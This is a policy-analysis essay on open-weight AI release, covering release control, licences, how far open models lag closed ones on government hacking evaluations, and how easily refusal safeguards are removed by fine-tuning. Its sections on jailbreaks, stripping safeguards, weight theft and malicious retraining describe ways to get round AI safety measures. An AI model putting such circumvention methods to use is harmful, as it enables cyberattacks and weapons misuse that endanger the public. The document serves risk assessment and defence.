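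GLM-5.2 matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet on more rows than it matches Olmo 3, because Z.ai also keeps its data and training code private. That gives a scientist a good reason to prefer Olmo 3. Someone worried about misuse would instead group GLM-5.2 with Olmo 3, because neither developer can recall or control the weights it has released.

### Where control changes

The best argument for keeping a binary starts from this difference. While a model runs only on computers belonging to the developer or a contracted host, the developer can monitor, repair and withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Publishing the weights ends all of these powers over the downloaded copies at once. If the developer later publishes the training data too, outsiders learn more, but the developer's control does not shrink any further.

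Transparency therefore comes in degrees, but the developer's control drops in one step, between the API and downloadable levels of Solaiman's ladder. This leaves aside staged release, which can stop at any point.

Even critics of the open–closed distinction accept the central fact that releasing weights is irreversible. Nobel and colleagues call the distinction simplistic, but write that once weights are public, "they cannot be taken back". They go too far in adding that developers cannot patch a model as they would patch software, because correcting what it has learned means training it again from scratch. Fine-tuning can correct some faults at modest cost, and an ordinary software company can't force people to update old copies either.

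The line belongs at the release of weights because they are the only component that is both impossible to recall and ready to use. Nobody can recall a published dataset or training script either, but a person who downloads those still has to carry out an expensive training run before any model exists. Published weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable hardware.

### What a delay is worth

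A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so waiting has value because it keeps open the choice to publish later. Economists call this option value.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 15% chance that its new model is dangerous. Publishing the weights would do 100 units of good if the model is harmless and 400 units of net harm if it is dangerous. The developer could test the model for six months first. The tests have a 50% chance of revealing a danger if there is one, and they never raise a false alarm. Waiting would lose 10 units of good if the model is harmless. The developer could instead offer the model through an API immediately and withdraw it if a danger appears within the same six months, by which time it would have done 40 units of harm.

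| Choice | Harmless (85%) | Dangerous, danger found (7.5%) | Dangerous, danger missed (7.5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +100 | −400 | −400 | +25 |
| Test for six months, then publish unless a danger appears | +90 | 0 | −400 | +46.5 |
| Offer an API now, recall if a danger appears | +100 | −40 | −400 | +52 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so a developer that asked only whether the benefits outweighed the risks would go ahead. It would do much better to wait. With an API, by contrast, starting at once is better than waiting, because a recall prevents most of the harm. The chance of danger and the quality of the information are the same in every row. Only the possibility of recall makes an immediate start the better choice. (The example gives API access the same benefits as published weights in order to isolate this effect. In reality,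 published weights offer some benefits that an API cannot.)

In general, waiting is better than publishing weights at once when

$$p \, s \, L > (1-p) \, c$$

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *s* the chance that the delay reveals the danger, *L* the harm from publishing a dangerous model, and *c* the good lost by waiting if the model is harmless. In the example, the left side is 30 and the right side 8.5. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the tests would catch at least one danger in seven.

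The same formula shows when waiting is a mistake. *L* should include only the harm this release adds (its marginal risk). If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, *L* might fall from 400 to 40. The left side then drops to 3, and the developer should publish at once. Waiting is also pointless if nobody learns anything in the meantime, and people learn very little from a model left untested on a company's servers.

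In practice, the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights is often short, and safety is often not the reason for it. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models. For American models it has frequently been a hundred days or more. RedMonk attributes earlier delays to safety reviews and most recent ones to commercial motives. A delay for commercial reasons can still produce useful information, but only if the developer uses the time for testing.

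Landay gives reasons to think *c* may be larger than developers assume. If only a few companies control the most capable models, they decide who gets access and at what price. The longer people use a closed service, the more of their history it holds and the harder it is for them to leave. A decision to stay closed can therefore become harder to reverse. But these effects build up gradually, so they count much more heavily against keeping a model closed for good than against a few months of testing.

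### The cost of running a large model

Many people who are free to download a model cannot run it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights in a file of about 1.56 terabytes, and according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of a high-end graphics processor at $32,000 in early 2025, and at that price 64 would cost about $2 million. Almost no private individual could afford that, but a sizeable company, a government or a rich criminal group could.

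Large models can sometimes run on much cheaper machines. Willison noted in January 2026 that people had run earlier Kimi models, with a trillion weights each, on a pair of $10,000 desktop computers. Kimi K3 would not fit on such a pair without further compression, because the two computers have about one terabyte of memory between them. But suitable hardware is likely to get cheaper, and anyone who saved the weights in 2026 can still use them when it does, so the cost of running a model protects the public only for a while.

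Most people who want to use a model this large will go to a company that hosts it or rent the processors. Hosts can run the same safeguards as a closed provider, so publishing weights doesn't always end monitoring, but each host, rather than the developer, decides whether to monitor. A user banned by one host can try another, or rent a machine and run the model without a host.

Solaiman and colleagues argue that access depends on much more than release. An easy interface lets people with few technical skills, including malicious ones, use a model whether its weights are public or private. For low-skill misuse, a poorly monitored chatbot may well matter more than a terabyte of released weights that few people can run. The line at weight release shows who has lost the power to intervene, but it is a poor measure of how many people can do harm today.

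### What licences can and cannot enforce

A developer can also try to keep some legal control through a model's licence. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence. Any business with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue from a product based on the model had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). RedMonk describes Kimi K3's licence as more restrictive. Alibaba put a version of Qwen 3.8-Max with 27 billion weights under the permissive Apache licence, but placed commercial restrictions on the version with 2.4 trillion.

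These licence terms may be hard to enforce. Most open licences depend on copyright, and RedMonk points out that courts have not settled whether copyright applies to model weights. If it doesn't, restrictive licences would lose much of their force, while permissive ones would lose almost nothing because they forbid so little. A developer could still argue that users accepted the terms as a contract, but someone who got the weights from a torrent may never have agreed to them. The Open Source Initiative's definition leaves the question open and does not require a licence for weights that are "free by their nature".

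Even a sound licence works only when the licensor can detect violations. If a large company leaves the required "Kimi K2" name off its product, the violation is public and the company has assets worth suing for. But the licensor cannot see someone using a model to write malware on a private computer, and a person willing to break criminal law is unlikely to worry about a licence. Restrictions on harmful uses therefore have the least effect on the people they are mainly meant to stop.

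A recent licensing dispute illustrates the same point with an opposite case. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models, and NVIDIA said it would adopt it for future models. Arcee AI, an American developer, moved its Trinity models to the licence, and its *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* tells users that they may modify, host and distil the models and sell products based on them. In August Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, asked the Open Source Initiative on the foundation's behalf to approve the licence. The lawyer Chestek, in *For Approval*, objected that its termination clause could make a user lose an entire business for failing to do something impossible.

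If Chestek is right, the licence gives a model's owner a great deal of power over honest businesses but no way to recall the model. After termination, a law-abiding company would have to stop using the weights, though the file would remain on every computer that has it. Licences can determine who may profit from a model, and perhaps who gets credit, but they are a weak substitute for control over access.

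### Gated downloads

Some developers give the weights only to people they approve, which blurs the line more than hardware or licences do. Solaiman calls this restriction "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer can't monitor this, though she adds that it is still some barrier. Meta lost control of LLaMA within two weeks of offering it to approved researchers. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

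The risk depends heavily on how many people receive a copy. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

The chance of a leak then comes to about 10% for 20 recipients and more than 99% for 1,000. A developer can reasonably hope to keep a model among a few testing partners under contract, but should plan for a model that a thousand researchers can download to become public.

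Gating also explains why the line at release is sharper for the weights file than for a developer's release plan. A developer may intend to publish in stages or to a limited group, but it keeps control only until the first copy gets out, and someone else may decide when that happens.

### Where a scale helps and where a line does

Scientists, buyers and consumer authorities need a scale of openness or, better, a list of the components released. A university choosing a model for research on memorisation needs the training data. A hospital may care more about documentation and a licence that allows medical use. An authority that wants to stop "open-washing", or advertising a model as more open than it is, needs exact labels such as the G7's. A yes-or-no label or a total score would mislead all of them.

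Rules about timing and control depend on the line between withholding and releasing a model's weights. If a government wants to see test results while a developer can still act on them, the deadline must be the release of the weights, whether or not the data and code are released too. Duties to repair a fault everywhere or withdraw a model also depend on this line, because a developer cannot carry them out once it has published the weights. The line does not show whether a particular release is wise. The smallest Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights, and Kimi K3 both cross it, but few people would want to treat them alike.

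Lawmakers create problems when they use a definition written for one purpose to serve the other. The EU's licence conditions make sense for rewarding sharing, since a licence that limits commercial use offers the public less. But if a legislature used the same definition to decide which developers must test their models before releasing the weights, a developer could avoid the tests by banning commercial use in its licence, even though the weights would be just as impossible to recall.

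## How long a closed model keeps a capability contained

A developer that withholds its weights can keep monitoring and repairing its model, and can withdraw it. People who argue for closed models usually also want to keep an ability, such as breaking into computer networks, away from anyone who would misuse it. Withholding the weights does this only until somebody else publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. In hacking, which researchers have measured most closely, that recently took about four to seven months.

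### How a capability spreads

The simplest route is independent catch-up, where other developers reach the same ability through their own work. In April 2026 Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that it equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Catching up does not always require a new base model. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

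Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, means a developer does not have to discover everything itself. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, so if the accusation is true, Moonshot probably did the copying late in K3's training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was strong at general tasks and weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few hacking examples to learn from.

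If that is right, filters on a closed service also limit what rivals can copy. But the same pattern would appear if writing attacks were harder to learn, or if Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular tests. Either way, Moonshot's next model caught up with a Claude model at hacking within months, so any protection did not last long.

A thief who copies the weights gets the model's full capability at once, without the developer's filters. A 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, takes about three and a half hours to transfer at a gigabit per second. Developers therefore have to restrict who can reach the file and watch for large transfers. How widely a stolen model spreads depends on the thief. Whoever leaked LLaMA made it public, but an intelligence service would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, and the public might never learn that the capability had spread.

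People can misuse a hosted model without copying it. Someone with a working jailbreak, or a customer who removes the model's refusals through hosted fine-tuning, can use a capability as soon as the service offers it. The provider can inspect fine-tuning jobs, but harmful intent isn't always visible in the training examples.

Published measurements of the lag estimate how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, with or without distillation. They exclude theft of a closed model's weights and misuse of the model through its hosted service, either of which can give malicious users a capability much sooner.

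### Calculating the lag

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model on date *D*, and it scores *s* on some test. If *T(s)* is the first date on which a closed model scored at least *s*, then

$$\text{lag} = D - T(s)$$

Raschka used this method with a general index of ability. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta published its weights, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind. The gap also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

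An open-weight model can lag a closed model by only a few months and still not be close to the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a similar index in June 2026, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 reaching the same level, and it doesn't show when an open model would reach 60.

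### What the hacking tests found

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the lag in hacking. It used 70 tasks that each tested a single skill, such as finding software flaws or working out how a program operates without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

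At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take the final data. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for hacking even when new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore longer than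 the four to seven months in AISI's headline.

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests. The newer ones were also cheaper to run than the Opus models. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

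The American assessment of GLM-5.2 used a different method. CAISI combined many tests on one scale with an approach based on item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a model that solves a task 20% of the time would solve it 71% of the time with 400 more points.

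CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, which matches AISI's results on narrow tasks. It found the model level with GPT-5.2 in overall ability, which implies a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test. Developers cannot train for a test they haven't seen, so CAISI's figure is probably the better guide. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 43.8% on that test, about level with GLM-5.2's 41.7%, but it was behind on hacking puzzles, with an estimated 32% against GLM-5.2's 39.3%.

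UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. The main test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model earns partial credit for stages such as making the program crash. The last stage is running any code the attacker likes, which gives them control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the last stage. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

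On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that step 17 is less than halfway in difficulty, because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

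AISI had warned in July that the lag might not stay short. The open-weight models in its tests had caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, a lag of 148 days, or just under five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

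*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had already done so. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and the model refused nothing. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the result shows that the models are roughly comparable but not which is better.

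None of these simulated networks had human defenders. The new ones included protections such as real-time antivirus software, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). The results show what the models could do to a small, weakly defended company, but they are weak evidence of what the models could do to a bank with a security team on duty.

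### Why the estimates differ

The estimates for a single model, GLM-5.2, range from just over three months to almost seven:

| Source | What it measured | Closed model matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Combined hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
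| AISI | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

The type of task accounts for much of the range. A long attack requires a model to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them over many hours, and weakness in one skill can stop the attack. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. It gave the simulated attack less weight than the narrow tasks because it had fewer such tests. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, took the longer lag as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest.

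The lag also varies outside hacking. The research group Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind the best closed models on its general index between January and May 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). On its combined measure of hacking, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that involves following the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

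Token limits matter most in long tasks. Models were still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. On the narrow tasks, AISI matched the same pairs of models when it allowed 50 million tokens per task, so the limit did not affect the comparison.

A limit on money would give a different picture from a limit on tokens. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed with a probability of

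$$1 - 0.98^{71} \approx 76\%$$

The 2% figure is invented, and cheap repeated attempts don't help if the model lacks a skill the attack requires. Real defenders may also notice dozens of failed attacks. Still, an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a cheap model can be more dangerous than its average score suggests.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. In CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench also varied between assessments, from 21.4% in CAISI's own to 24.4% in the joint one. That 3-point difference is more than a third as large as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

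Both institutes tested the closed models with the filters switched off, which is the right comparison for judging how far the underlying abilities have spread. But the public never had access to those models without filters, so when an open-weight model matches one, the public gains more than one would infer from the scores.

Finally, researchers choose different closed models for comparison. Raschka counts only publicly available ones, while AISI's December result measures the lag from Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to approved partners. The end date can vary too. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later.

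### Whether the gap is widening

On one popular index, the gap between open and closed models shrank steadily from the summer of 2024. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend and projected that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not believe the projection, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the gap was still about three months on the related index that Raschka used, from the same testing firm.

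Epoch AI's general index points slightly the other way. The average lag it measures rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the score gap rose from about 7 points to 8. However, Tech Jack Solutions reports an uncertainty range of 7 to 11 points for the newer score gap, so the change may be only noise.

There is a better argument that the gap is growing in ability even as it shrinks in months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 about six months behind and wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now" (thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*). If ability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months leaves the closed models ahead by a factor of

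$$2^{L/d}$$

AISI once estimated that AI hacking ability doubled every eight months, but in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. With the older doubling time and the middle of the older lag range (eight months), closed models were ahead of open-weight models in hacking ability by a factor of 2. With the newer doubling time and a lag of five and a half months, the factor is about 2.3. On these figures, the lag shortened but the gap in ability grew slightly. If ability had instead been doubling every 4.7 months all along, the earlier factor would have been 3.3, and the gap in ability would have narrowed too.

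Developers test closed models before announcing them, so a closed model probably reached any given score earlier than public records show. This would make the true lag longer than the measured one. Most defenders gain no extra time from this, because they cannot prepare with a model they have never heard of. Thieves could also steal the model's weights before it is announced.

The leading closed developers may widen the gap further because they can spend far more on computing power, but the measurements do not yet show a clear trend. Most estimates since 2025 fall between three and eight months, and they vary more with the test used than with the year.

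### Turning a lag into preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Not all of it is available for preparation. Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability appears on day 0, and a company that makes hospital software gets access on day 30. Its engineers need 45 days to search their code for flaws and 35 days to write and test the repairs. The hospitals then need 45 days to install them. The last hospital is protected on day 155:

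$$30 + 45 + 35 + 45 = 155$$

These durations are invented, but they show how much depends on the first few weeks. The table compares this schedule with one in which the company gets immediate access and finishes on day 125.

| Time until an open-weight model matches the ability | Access on day 30 | Access on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (122 days) | Exposed for 33 days | Exposed for 3 days |
| 148 days, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 | Exposed for 7 days | 23 days to spare |
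| 7 months (213 days) | 58 days to spare | 88 days to spare |

The last stage carries an added risk because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could use a repair to build attacks before users had received the update. The hospitals may therefore be in danger during the 45 days of installation, even if no open-weight model could have found the flaw unaided.

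Project Glasswing tried to use the delay. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the project's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. These researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its caution worked. By their account, the head start ended with GLM-5.3, whose weights were released four to five months after Mythos Preview.

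The number of flaws found is impressive, but each one remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerabilities strained emergency response teams. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought this looked like the system working, since more people were now trying to patch the internet. The wave also suggests that the repairs were far from finished when the head start ended.

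### What the delay is worth

The evidence suggests that keeping weights closed delays the spread of a capability but does not prevent it. Some people think the delay is enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are under control and open ones are dangerous, a lead of about six months gives the closed models time to warn people, prepare and help plan a response. Closed developers also renew the lead by releasing better models before open-weight models catch up, so defenders can always use stronger tools than those anyone can download.

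This argument is strongest when defenders can fix the weakness quickly. Once a hospital has patched a flaw in its software, attackers can't use that flaw, whatever model they download later. A five-month delay helps much less when there is no quick fix. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, defenders might need a new vaccine or better ventilation in public buildings, and either could take years. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, so the length of the delay for biology is also uncertain.

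The delay also depends on other developers. Anthropic can keep Mythos 5 private forever, but the capability becomes public as soon as another developer publishes a model that matches it. Restricting Mythos 5 to approved partners did not produce an unusually long delay, perhaps because Anthropic also sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5. Blocking distillation, protecting weights from theft and limiting rivals' access to chips might add months, but a developer gains little from the extra time unless it helps others prepare.

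Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Martin, expects the closed models of December 2026 to have open-weight equivalents in 2027. A government that asks a company to keep a model closed can therefore treat the containment as temporary, and decide at the start who will get early access and what they should repair before an open-weight equivalent appears.

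## Whether a safe model stays safe after release

An open-weight model that matches a restricted closed one would be less worrying if its developer could make it safe before publishing the weights. Many developers try to do this by training the model to refuse harmful requests, then testing whether it does. But the test covers only the developer's own version, and the result may not hold for the new versions other people make after release.

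### One release, many versions

Many users share versions of a model that they have fine-tuned, merged or compressed, and some make these versions to remove its safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since OpenAI released the open-weight model in August 2025. A person who wants a model without safeguards often doesn't need to know how to remove them, because somebody else has already done it.

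Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that common, harmless datasets can have this effect. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes, for example, may not notice that the new version refuses fewer dangerous requests. If the hospital shares that version, other users also get a model with weaker safeguards.

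Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly. They advise developers to assess both the model they release and the range of versions that others are likely to make from it. This is a change for Z.ai, which, according to The Next Web, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### Ability with and without refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much refusals conceal. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, before and after removing the safeguards. To estimate each model's dangerous ability, they multiplied two results:

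$$\text{effective dangerous ability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The test's questions are harmless in themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

Most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests with safeguards, but compliance rose as high as 95% without them. Accuracy hardly changed, so refusal training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

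Larger models had more of this knowledge, with accuracy rising from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. At 5% compliance, these two models would score 0.03 and 0.04 and look almost equally harmless. At 95% compliance, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. The difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them therefore grows with scale, and a developer that tests only the safeguarded version will not see it.

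The product is a rough measure, since a model that passes an exam of harmless questions might still answer dangerous ones poorly. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. However, they studied only these two families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

A small difference between a released model and a version stripped of its safeguards can mean that the released model already complied with dangerous requests. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Stripping its safeguards would therefore change little on those tasks.

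### Testing the worst case

A useful verdict on an open-weight model has to cover the most dangerous version that a capable person could make from it. Let *D(m)* be the model's dangerous ability after a modification *m*, such as further training. For someone with a budget *B*, the worst case is

$$W(B) = \max_{m \,:\, \text{cost}(m) \le B} D(m)$$

No developer can try every modification to its model, so nobody can calculate the worst-case score exactly. A developer can attack its own model as hard as possible and record the highest score it reaches. The true worst case is at least that high.

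OpenAI ran a test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers trained a version that almost never refused, then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level there.

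They compared the retrained models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Retrained gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The original gpt-oss | Much higher on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing | Slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error |
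| o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests, behind on the others | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Ahead or about level | Not tested |
| Human experts | Ahead on long written answers, behind at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No measured comparison |

SecureBio, a non-profit, ran further biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well on these as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. In the simulated network attacks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them.

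OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model to High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

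The study is much stronger evidence than a refusal test, although it probably missed some of the model's potential. In hacking, the researchers tried several other ways to improve the model, and none added more than four percentage points, which suggests they were close to the limit of what they knew how to do. But a single team chose the methods, the training sets were fairly small, and the team did not put back the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study may also have overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing risks, because the other open-weight models did not receive the same malicious training.

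Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured the model against a shifting baseline, using its own framework and without outside oversight. If every developer may release a model that scores three points above the best existing open-weight model, each release would add little, but ten in a row could raise the best open-weight score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues see the same danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

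The reassuring hacking result also dates from 2025. A worst-case study of a newer model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would start from a much higher level of hacking ability, before any malicious training.

### Defences added after training

Developers want to release models whose safeguards survive retraining. One approach is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Tamper-resistant training also tries to make the unwanted ability difficult to restore.

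Researchers often measure resistance in steps, each a single adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Developers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Leading methods of refusal training and unlearning failed within dozens of steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

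*TamperBench* (2026) reports similar results. Current defences of this type largely failed in its tests of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Independent tests like these deserve more weight than tests by a defence's inventors, because inventors tend to prepare for the attacks they have in mind.

These defences probably fail because late training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves much of that knowledge in the weights. An attacker only has to recover what the model has already learned, which takes far less training than teaching it from scratch.

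### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering hazardous material from the training data avoids this problem and is the most durable defence so far. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

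They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, but found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. They therefore removed questions that a model could answer by such tricks, and also used a version that showed the model one possible answer at a time. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and showed no overall loss of ability outside biology.

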